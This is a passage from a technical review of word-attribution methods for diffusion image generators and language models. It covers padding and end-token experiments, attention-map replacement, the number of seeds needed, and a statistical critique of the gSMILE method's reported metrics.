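The encoder can also put a word's meaning in tokens the user didn't write. Software adds an end token to each prompt before the padding. CLIP's training compares only the vector at the end token with the picture, so that vector has to summarise the whole caption.

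In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024), Yi, Li and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and swapped their end tokens after encoding. The pictures tended to follow the prompt that supplied the end token, especially in the shapes of objects. Combining the words of "a blue bird" with the end token of "a brown chair" produced a chair, although some information from the original words remained. *The Curious Case of End Token* (2024) uses the same swap to edit pictures, for example by giving "a nurse" the end token of a prompt about a man with eyeglasses.

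In *Padding Tone*, Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025) compared six generators on 500 prompts with ten seeds each. They kept either the word vectors or the padding vectors and replaced the others with clean padding, which are vectors from a text that contained only padding. The comparison below uses the kernel inception distance (KID) between the resulting images and those generated from the full prompts. KID is near zero when two sets of images have similar visual features.

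| Generator | Text encoder | Only words kept | Only padding kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux | Fixed | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Fixed | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Fixed | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| LDM | Trained for images | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | Trained for images | 7.37 | 0.48 |

In the generators with a fixed encoder, the encoder's output for the padding contributed almost nothing. In LLaMA-UNet, whose developers had trained the encoder on image generation, the padding alone reproduced the original collection of images better than the words did. Most of this information was in the padding nearest the prompt. The first fifth of the padding gave a CLIP score of 0.30, the second 0.23 and the third 0.17. KID compares collections, so it could miss changes in individual images that cancel out overall.

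The end token was important even where padding was not. In Stable Diffusion 2, the end token alone gave a CLIP score of 0.31, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt. In a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, Kaplan and colleagues found that 62% of pictures made from the end token alone matched the prompt, compared with 73% when all tokens were kept. An attribution computed only from the word vectors of such a generator omits the end token's vector, which is the most informative one.

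Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, dispute the conclusion that padding is unimportant in Stable Diffusion. They studied version 1.4 with 458 prompts for which it nearly copies a training picture. After blanking groups of vectors with zeros, they compared each new picture with the original from the same seed, using a network that detects copies:

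| Vectors changed | Similarity to original | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| End token set to zero | 0.95 ± 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Words set to zero | 0.42 ± 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Words and padding replaced by the end token | 0.49 ± 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Padding set to zero | 0.07 ± 0.06 | 0.29 |

The ± values are average standard deviations across ten seeds. Padding clearly mattered more than words for reproducing the copied picture. But the CLIP score fell equally in both cases, so the table doesn't show that padding mattered more for matching the prompt.

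Much of the disagreement with Toker and colleagues may come from differences between the models. Version 1.4 fills the empty positions with copies of the end token, so each copy is nearly as informative as the original, which explains why removing only one of them had little effect. Version 2.1 uses a neutral padding token. The operators differ too. In cross-attention, a zero vector has a key and a value of zero, so it can still receive attention while contributing nothing. Dozens of zero vectors may damage the picture by diluting the contributions of the other tokens. Clean padding is closer to the model's training inputs.

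Ordinary prompts also behave differently from memorised ones. When Kim and No set 70% of the padding vectors to zero on 1,500 ordinary prompts, the average CLIP score fell only from 0.35 to 0.34, probably because the remaining copies and the end token were enough. *STEDiff* (2026) reports that in complex prompts the later padding vectors become less similar to the first end token. This suggests that the copies lose some of the context, though similarity does not measure influence.

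### Influence that moves while the picture forms

The text vectors in transformer-based generators keep changing after they leave the encoder, so Toker and colleagues repeated their test inside Flux. They ran the full prompt alongside a prompt made only of padding. Before every attention layer at every step, they replaced the chosen vectors with the corresponding ones from the padding run.

The pictures had a CLIP similarity to the originals of 0.72 when only the real prompt's padding was kept, 0.91 when only its words were kept, and 0.46 when all the vectors came from clean padding. The padding therefore carried some information about the picture, but less than the words did. For a prompt about a raccoon napping in a cosy living room, the padding produced a cosy style but matched the rest of the prompt poorly. So Flux's padding is almost empty when generation starts and takes in visual information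 as the picture is generated.

*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* describes a similar shift in Qwen-Image, which adds a few fixed template tokens after the user's words. On prompts averaging eight word tokens, five template tokens received 76% of the attention from image to text. Yet they contained little about the prompt when they left the encoder. Replacing them with an average from 100 other prompts produced pictures with a median similarity of 0.99 to the originals.

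The researchers concluded from further interventions inside the image model that the template tokens hold the object's identity during generation. In their account, the words affect the picture in the first layer, the template tokens take the identity from the picture in the second, and later layers use the template tokens. Blanking the template tokens only at the encoder's output would not reveal this role.

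The timing of a removal can matter as much as its position. Infinity-2B builds a picture from coarse to fine scales. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) reports that removing one heavily attended token from the first scale onwards cut the model's score on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the requested objects, from 64.6 to 11.4. Removing the same token from the fourth scale onwards left the score at 62.9. Removing heavily attended tokens from Flux made almost no difference, so a large attention weight was a poor guide to importance in that model.

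### Replacing attention maps

*Prompt-to-Prompt* (Hertz et al., 2022) edits pictures by changing where they attend to the words of the prompt. The software generates a picture from one prompt and stores its cross-attention maps, then runs an edited prompt from the same seed, replacing the new maps with the stored ones. The new picture tends to keep the old layout. *Divide-and-Denoise* (Gupta, Barabanshchikova et al., 2026) cites this work as an example of controlling generation by substituting attention maps.

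The attention formula suggests why it works. If an edited prompt changes the value vectors v_i and weights λ_i to v′_i and λ′_i, and the picture's own state is the same, a layer's output at one position changes by

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\,(v'_i-v_i)+\sum_i(\lambda'_i-\lambda_i)\,v'_i$$

Keeping the old maps removes the second sum, leaving only the effect of placing new content in the old locations. When the layout stays the same, this is evidence that the maps help determine where things go and are more than a by-product of the picture.

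Replacing attention maps is weaker evidence that a single word's map shows that word's influence. The usual replacement changes the maps for many tokens, layers and steps together, so it doesn't isolate one map. An ordinary edit changes both sums, so holding the maps fixed shows only part of the edit's effect. The value vector at "hat" may carry both the hat's colour and its shape.

Some maps appear to have little effect. During the late steps of Qwen-Image, the template study removed the quarter of all attention heads that attended most to the user's words, and the GenEval score fell by only 1.4 points. According to *Seg4Diff*, disturbing attention outside the ninth block of Stable Diffusion 3 mostly left the pictures' content intact. Yi and colleagues dropped the text from the later steps of Stable Diffusion, which saved over 25% of the computation and hardly changed the pictures.

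A map that adds up attention weights over all layers and steps, as DAAM's does, combines weights that shape the picture with weights that could change with little effect. To interpret the map causally, one has to change the particular weights in it and see how the picture changes. For example, one could reduce the attention to "hat" over the frog's head, raise the attention to padding to compensate, and compare the result with the same reduction elsewhere in the picture.

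### How many seeds an estimate needs

An attribution can describe a word's effect on one picture or on the pictures a prompt produces in general. An attribution for one picture applies to the prompt and seed together, and deleting the word again with the same seed gives the same result. Describing the general effect requires averaging over seeds, and the word may matter a lot for some seeds and not at all for others.

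Suppose that 80% of pictures show a red hat with the full prompt and 55% do after an edit. Using the same seeds for both prompts, let b be the share of seeds for which the hat disappears and c the share for which it newly appears. The effect is b − c, and its standard error over n seeds is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If b is 0.30 and c is 0.05, the effect is 0.25. Ten seeds give a 95% margin of about ±0.33, which is too wide to show that the word had any effect. About 110 seeds narrow the margin to ±0.10. Using different seeds for the two prompts would require about 157 per prompt for the same precision. Reusing seeds across the two prompts helps less if the edit rearranges the picture so much that the two outcomes are nearly independent.

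The five or ten seeds used in the studies above are reasonable for averages over hundreds of prompts, but they give little information about one word in one prompt. When Kim and No blanked the word vectors, similarity to the original had a standard deviation of 0.18 across seeds. With that much variation, estimating the average for one prompt to within 0.05 would take about 50 seeds.

That figure comes from memorised prompts, for which the original pictures barely change with the seed. Those pictures differed between seeds by only 0.04 on a scale of perceptual difference, compared with 0.67 after Kim and No changed the padding token and blanked the end token. An ordinary prompt has no such fixed picture, so its word effects may well vary more. An investigator should therefore estimate the spread from a pilot run.

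Attention also varies with the seed. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) describes a method that chooses seeds by how much attention the main nouns receive. Evaluating an attribution only on these seeds will make it look more reliable than it is, because the method leaves out pictures with weak attention to a noun, where the map is most likely to mislead.

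### Word order and paraphrase

In an encoder that passes information only forwards, a word's vector can carry information only from that word and those before it. The vector at "hat" can therefore take in "red" in "a frog wearing a red hat", but not in "a frog wearing a hat that is red". Deleting the colour might have the same effect on both prompts, while blanking the vector at "red" might have a much larger effect on the second. An attribution based on vectors should then differ between the prompts, even though the meaning and the picture are the same.

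Kaplan and colleagues found signs of an order effect in Nano-Banana, a closed generator whose vectors they could not inspect. They replaced the misleading word in each of their ambiguous prompts, such as "baseball" with "football" in "bats flying above a baseball stadium". In 26% of the prompts, the intended meaning appeared only after the replacement. The rate was 42% when the ambiguous word came after the misleading one. The prompts compared may differ in more than word order, so writing each prompt in both orders would be a better test.

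Paraphrasing an image prompt raises the matching problems described earlier for text, and the seed adds noise. Comparing two wordings fairly means using the same set of seeds for both, checking that the target is equally common under each, and then deleting the matching word from both. If deleting "red" lowers the share of red hats by 0.80 in one wording and deleting "scarlet" lowers it by 0.75 in the other, with margins of ±0.10, the data give no reason to think the word's influence changed.

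### Testing an attribution by removal

These studies blank vectors, exchange them or replace words, but none ranks the prompt's words and then checks whether deleting the highest-ranked word changes the picture most. The deletions by Zawar and colleagues come closer, but cover only a few selected examples. A systematic test of this kind would be the equivalent, for word-to-region maps, of comprehensiveness for text attributions.

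A deletion test could use 100 prompts with eight content words each. Each prompt gets a target fixed in advance, such as the presence of a red hat. The test generates pictures from the full prompt and from eight versions with one content word deleted, using ten seeds per version, for 9,000 pictures in total. The attribution passes if, averaged over the prompts, deleting its top word lowers the target more than deleting a random content word does. A second version of the test should replace the word with a neutral one, because deletion can leave an odd prompt such as "a frog wearing a red". Repeating the test with blanked vectors would show whether an attribution that fails when words are changed still succeeds for the image model.

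DAAM and similar methods produce a map for each word, so to rank words, the investigator also has to choose how to reduce each map to one score. Adding up a map's values favours words with broad, weak attention, and taking the peak favours words for small objects. The investigator should also check the map's location by comparing pictures generated with and without the word. If the map for "red" covers the hat, the two pictures should differ mainly there. But the frog may move between the pictures, which makes the pixel differences hard to interpret.

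Image editors make that check easier because the source picture keeps most of the layout fixed. With a photograph of a frog and the instruction "Put a red hat on the frog", one can delete "red" and see whether the outputs differ only at the hat. An instruction to change nothing would show how much the editor alters the rest of the picture anyway. The source picture also needs to vary, because deleting "red" may change nothing if the frog already wears a red hat, even though the word determines the hat's colour when the frog starts without one. gSMILE, covered in the next section, also alters the words of editing instructions.

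## gSMILE: one method judged by five measures on text generators and image editors

gSMILE is one of the few attribution methods that researchers have tried on both text and images, which is possible because it needs only prompts and outputs. It adapts SMILE, a variant of LIME that Aslansefat and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2023. *Mapping the Mind of an Instruction-based Image Editing using SMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2024) first applied SMILE to image editors. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) then applied it to language models, and *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025), a master's thesis, covers both. These works judge the method by five measures on language models and by four of the same measures on image editors. None of the five is a removal test with a random baseline.

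### From altered prompts to a heat map

gSMILE has five steps:

1. Run the generator on the original prompt and keep the output as a reference.
2. Make many altered prompts by dropping or replacing words, and generate a new output for each. An image editor receives the same source image every time.
3. Measure how far each new output is from the reference.
4. Give more weight to altered prompts that are closer to the original.
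5. Fit a linear model that predicts the output distance from the words that remain, and use its coefficients as scores.

According to Dehghani, the experiments altered instructions mainly by dropping words. For the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing", the altered versions include "to make snowing" and "Transform the to it".

Outputs are compared by Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. For text, gSMILE uses a version called Word Mover's Distance, which represents every word as a vector:

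$$\mathrm{WMD}=\min_{T\ge 0}\sum_{k,l}T_{kl}\,d(w_k,w_l)$$

T_kl is the amount moved from word k of one text to word l of the other, and d is the distance between the two words' vectors. Turning "snowy street" into "sunny street" leaves "street" in place and moves half of the total from "snowy" to "sunny". If the vectors for "snowy" and "sunny" are 0.8 apart, the distance between the texts is 0.4. The measure ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have a distance of zero. A prompt word whose only effect was to reverse who did what in the reply would therefore get no credit.

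For images, gSMILE first uses the DINOv2 network to turn each picture into visual features, then computes the distance between those features instead of between pixels.

gSMILE fits the linear model as LIME does. The number it predicts is Δ_j, the distance between the outputs of altered prompt j and the original prompt, and the weight of each altered prompt is

$$w_j=\exp\!\Big(-\big(\delta_j/\sigma\big)^2\Big)$$

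Here δ_j is the Word Mover's Distance between the two prompts, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. A prompt at a distance of half σ has a weight of 0.78, and one at twice σ has a weight of 0.02. Keeping an influential word in the prompt keeps the output close to the reference, so the word's coefficient is negative, and the size of the coefficient shows how influential the word is.

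gSMILE also has a filter. It uses 100,000 random reshufflings to test whether each output distance could be due to chance, then discards altered prompts whose outputs did not differ significantly from the reference. This is risky, because the discarded prompts are the evidence that the missing words did not matter. Suppose "French" alone determines the reply to "Summarise the report in French". Every altered prompt that keeps "French" would produce much the same reply and be discarded. All the remaining prompts would lack the word, and the fit could not estimate its coefficient. This may not have happened in practice. For the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", the published statistics match a fit to all 32 altered prompts.

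Dehghani and colleagues' theoretical argument gives little support to the linear model, so the case for it depends on how well it fits. They argue that small changes to the prompt cause small changes in the output, which makes a straight line a good local approximation. But the output distance is zero at the original prompt and never negative, so at that point it must either have a slope of zero or have a corner, like the absolute value function, where no single slope exists. Dropping a word is also a large change to a short prompt.

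### Distance without direction

A coefficient measures how much a word changes the output, but not what kind of change it makes. If dropping "French" produces an English summary and dropping "report" produces a question about what to summarise, both words may get the same score. An attribution for the probability of a French reply would distinguish them.

One of the paper's examples has this problem. Dehghani and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for the meaning of life "from men's perspective" and "from women's perspective". The heat map gave "women" more weight than "men", which they interpret as a sign of possible bias. The score could be higher because the reply for women contained stereotypes, or merely because it mentioned women more often. The heat map can't show which explanation is right, but reading the replies would. They also examined an instruction that Google researchers had optimised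 for maths problems and found that "arithmetic" was among its most influential words. This doesn't show that the word helped the model get the right answer, because gSMILE doesn't check whether the answer is correct.

Random variation in the outputs adds to the distances. The paper defines Δ_j as the distance between two distributions of possible outputs, but the procedure compares one output with another. A second reply to the unchanged prompt might also differ from the reference, especially for an open question about the meaning of life. Comparing several replies to the original prompt would show how large this effect is.

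### Agreement with keywords and benchmark scores

Dehghani and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (GPT-3.5 here), the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 and Claude 2.1. The measure they call accuracy compares the scores with keywords they chose themselves, such as "meaning" and "life". They used ten prompts and variations of them, with 64 altered versions each:

| Model | Published benchmark accuracy | Words classified correctly | F1 | AUROC |
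|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 70.0% | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 68.8% | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The AUROC values are well above 0.5, so the maps usually rank the keywords above other words. This is evidence of plausibility, since the keywords are the words the researchers expected to matter.

The maps may also do no better than a trivial rule that scores each word by its position in the prompt. In "What is the meaning of life", the words score from 1 to 6. With "meaning" and "life" as the keywords, "life" outranks all four other words and "meaning" outranks three, so AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. The rule also gets 0.875 on "could you please make this rainy", an example from the image-editing paper with "make" and "rainy" as keywords. These are only two prompts, and the rule might do worse on the rest of the test set, but they show why an AUROC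 of 0.84 needs a baseline other than 0.5.

The gSMILE paper measures faithfulness as the correlation between keyword agreement and the models' published benchmark accuracy. For AUROC the correlation is 0.994, which the paper describes as evidence that attribution quality can serve as a proxy for a model's reliability. With only three models, however, the two-sided p-value is about 0.07. For the other two columns the correlations are about 0.80, with p-values of about 0.4. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 3.1 have nearly the same benchmark accuracy and the same AUROC, so the AUROC correlation mostly reflects Claude 2.1's higher values on both. Rounding also matters with so few points, and the correlation could be as low as 0.94 with unrounded AUROC values.

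This measure rests on the reasonable idea that a better model may rely on more relevant words, in which case faithful maps should agree better with the keywords. But even a strong correlation across a hundred models would describe averages, and would not show that the marked words in any particular prompt drove the output.

### An added symbol and repeated runs

Dehghani and colleagues measured stability by adding one token to the end of each of ten prompts and computing the Jaccard overlap between the important words before and after. According to the thesis, the addition was three asterisks. The average overlap was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for LLaMA 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1.

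These values are hard to interpret without knowing how many words counted as important. In a six-word prompt, two random pairs of words have an average overlap of 0.24, while two random sets of four average 0.52. The results for LLaMA and Claude are above chance if each map marks two words and below chance if it marks four. The change is also much milder than a paraphrase, because every original word stays in place.

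The consistency measure is how much a word's coefficient varies across ten runs on the same prompt, "What is the meaning of life?", with 64 altered prompts per run. The standard deviation was 0.005 for GPT-3.5, 0.033 for Claude 2.1 and 0.066 for LLaMA 3.1. Whether these values are small depends on how much the coefficients differ between words. If the true coefficients of two words differed by 0.05, LLaMA's variation would reverse their order in about 30% of runs.

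The GPT-3.5 value is surprisingly low. The published error of the linear fit suggests that the coefficients should vary by roughly 0.06 if each run drew new altered prompts. Deleting words from a six-word prompt gives only 64 versions, including the original and the empty prompt, so every run may have used all 64. The measure would then show that GPT-3.5's replies barely changed between runs, but not how much the choice of altered prompts matters.

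If GPT-3.5 was equally repeatable on the other prompts, run-to-run noise can't explain why adding asterisks changed so many of the words scored as important. Either the model responded to the asterisks, or several words had such similar scores that a tiny change could reorder them. Removing the words from both versions of the prompt would help show which.

### How well the linear model fits

The fidelity measure is a weighted R², the share of the weighted variation in output distances that the linear model accounts for:

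$$R_w^2=1-\frac{\sum_j w_j(\Delta_j-\hat\Delta_j)^2}{\sum_j w_j(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta_w)^2}$$

The hat marks the linear model's prediction, and the bar marks the weighted average. With 32 altered versions of "What is the meaning of life?", R² was 0.71 for both GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 3.1 and 0.70 for Claude 2.1.

These values come from the same altered prompts that the linear model was fitted to, which makes the fit look better than it is. With six coefficients and a constant, the model would reach an average R² of 6/31, or 0.19, even if the 32 output distances were pure noise. Dehghani and colleagues also report an adjusted R² that corrects for this, with values between 0.62 and 0.64. But the correction treats all 32 prompts as equally informative, while the fit gives more weight to those closest to the original. If eight prompts had nearly all the weight, pure noise would give an average R² of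 about 0.86.

The fit was usually worse with more altered prompts. For comparison, this table includes the two image editors for which Dehghani ran the same experiment:

| Altered prompts | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA 3.1 | Claude 2.1 | Instruct-Pix2Pix | Img2Img-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 128 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
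| 256 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

Claude's value of 0.72 with 32 prompts differs from the 0.70 reported elsewhere in the same paper, perhaps because it comes from another run.

If the alterations were all deletions, a six-word prompt would have 64 possible versions, and 256 altered prompts would cover nearly all of them, about four times each. In that case, the values of 0.24 to 0.43 are a better guide than 0.70 to how well a linear model describes the language models' behaviour on this prompt. The fit could be poor because some words affect the reply only in combination. In the extreme case where dropping any word changes the reply completely, an unweighted linear model would account for only about 10% of the variation across the 64 versions.

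Dehghani and colleagues interpret the fall in R² as a trade-off, because the prediction errors often fell too. For GPT-3.5, the weighted squared error fell from 0.039 with 32 prompts to 0.012 with 256. R² and the error can both fall only if the output distances became less varied, here by a factor of six or seven. Taking more samples of the same kind should not reduce the variation this way, so something besides the number of prompts probably changed between the settings.

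The choice of Wasserstein distance also relied on R². For GPT-3.5, using it for both prompts and outputs gave an R² of 0.71, compared with 0.32 for cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. But changing the output distance changes the target that the linear model has to predict. The comparison shows that Wasserstein distances were easier to predict with a linear model, but it doesn't show which target better captures what a user cares about.

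### The same measures on image editors

The image experiments used Instruct-Pix2Pix, Img2Img-Turbo and Diffusers-Inpaint, which can fill in a chosen part of a picture. Dehghani and colleagues tried ten instructions on one image and one instruction on ten images, with 30 altered instructions each time. For stability they added three hash signs to the instruction, and for consistency they repeated the analysis 1,000 times. The thesis reports the same results:

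| | Instruct-Pix2Pix | Img2Img-Turbo | Diffusers-Inpaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword AUROC, ten instructions | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Keyword AUROC, ten images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Jaccard overlap after added symbol | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0.127 | 0.008 | 0.078 |
| Weighted R², 64 altered instructions | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.13 |

The published variance and standard deviation for Diffusers-Inpaint, 0.0776 and 0.0060, appear to be swapped, since 0.0776 squared is about 0.0060. The table uses the corrected order.

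For Diffusers-Inpaint, both AUROC values are below the 0.5 expected by chance, but not by enough to show that the maps systematically avoid the keywords. With ten seven-word instructions and one keyword in each, random scores would usually average between about 0.3 and 0.7. The maps classified 77% of words correctly for the ten images, which is less than the 86% that a map marking no words would get if one word in seven was a keyword.

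All three editors have the same stability score, an overlap of 0.85, so the score does not reveal the problem. If the maps for Diffusers-Inpaint are mostly noise, the overlap may be high because the software reused the same random draws or because it counted most of the words as important. For example, two random sets of six words from a seven-word instruction overlap by 0.76 on average.

Dehghani attributes the low R² to the editor's poor performance. If the editor ignored the instruction to add snow, a faithful map should not give "snowing" a high score, and a low AUROC would be expected. The maps could also be wrong, since the coefficients of a linear model that accounts for 13% of the variation may be mostly noise. Keyword agreement can't show whether the low AUROC comes from the editor or the maps.

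The evidence for Instruct-Pix2Pix is more direct, because the thesis includes the edited pictures. "To make snowing" still produced snow, while "weather to" and "Transform the to it" did not. This small removal test agrees with the heat maps, in which "snowing" had the most influence across ten photographs. But these are selected examples of a word whose effect is obvious. They don't show whether the scores are right for "make", "weather" or the other words, or for an instruction with several important parts.

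The phrasing of an instruction also affected the scores. Dehghani and colleagues used ten images to compare nouns, adjectives, "-ing" forms and phrases with "make" or "must". For snow, nouns and adjectives gave more consistent results than "-ing" forms and phrases such as "make it". The experiment used LIME, so it doesn't test gSMILE's stability under paraphrase.

### The case for a black-box method, and its limits

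Dehghani and colleagues make a good case for working without access to the model's internals. Many people can use proprietary models only through a vendor's interface, so they can't see gradients or attention. Methods that use internals, such as Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how a model's features affect one another, are available mainly to people with privileged access. gSMILE can also explain a text generator and an image editor with almost the same software.

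Some claims about gSMILE go further than the evidence. The language-model paper says that its interpretability "matches or surpasses industry standards", based on an example showing a gSMILE heat map next to an attribution graph. The two explain different things, and the comparison doesn't measure which is more accurate. The paper also concludes that gSMILE is more stable than LIME, but it reports stability results only for gSMILE. The evidence that gSMILE is harder to manipulate comes from earlier work with classifiers.

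gSMILE is slower than LIME, though not by much. With 60 altered prompts, it took 171 seconds for GPT-3.5 compared with 157 for LIME. The difference was 5% to 9% for the three language models and 5% to 24% for the three editors, because most of the time goes into generating outputs.

Dehghani and colleagues acknowledge that dropping a word can change the output a great deal even when the prompt's meaning is mostly intact, which undermines the assumption that the model behaves smoothly near the original prompt. Damaged prompts can also make a language model invent facts, which adds noise to the scores. Some analyses use 1,024 altered prompts for one input, which is expensive through a commercial interface. Dehghani adds in the thesis that deletion can break a sentence's grammar and push the generator outside its normal range. Dehghani did not try synonyms or paraphrases as alterations, or surrogates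 that can represent non-linear behaviour.

The language models are also old. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and Claude 2.1 date from 2023, and LLaMA 3.1 from 2024. Missing words may affect newer models less, and many newer models generate intermediate reasoning before they answer. The published numbers may therefore not hold for them, though the method still applies.

### A removal test that would decide the question

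Dehghani and colleagues list causal verification as future work, including changing one token while keeping the rest of the context fixed. This would take little computation for a short prompt. "What is the meaning of life?" has 15 possible pairs of words. An investigator could delete each pair, generate ten new replies each time, and check whether deleting the two highest-scoring words changes the reply more than deleting the other pairs does. This would take 150 replies, plus about ten to the original prompt to measure how much replies vary when the prompt stays the same. The replies have to be new because gSMILE has already fitted its scores to the old ones.

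Longer prompts need a random sample of word sets. The test could use 100 prompts of 30 words each and delete the six highest-scoring words from each prompt. For comparison, it would delete 20 random sets of six words, one set at a time. Five replies to each version, including the original, would make 11,000 replies in total. Each random set should contain as many content words as the highest-scoring set. The position rule should be another baseline.

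The outcome should not be Word Mover's Distance alone, because gSMILE's scores are built to predict it. A judge model could also check whether the new reply keeps the main points of the original. The investigator should repeat the test with neutral replacements instead of deletions. If changing the marked words affects the reply more than changing random words, with both deletion and replacement, there is good evidence that gSMILE's ranking is faithful for these outcomes. If the marked words have no more effect than random ones, the keyword results show only that the maps look sensible. The investigator can also test the sizes of the scores by using the linear model to predict the effects of new combinations of deletions and computing R² on those predictions.

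For image editors, the investigator could use the deletion test from the previous section, with the presence of snow as the target and at least 20 seeds for each instruction. Some instructions should put the keyword early, as in "Add snow to the street", so that a method biased towards the last word can't pass. The test should include Diffusers-Inpaint despite its poor results. If deleting "snowing" affects its pictures no more than deleting another word does, its low keyword scores were accurate.
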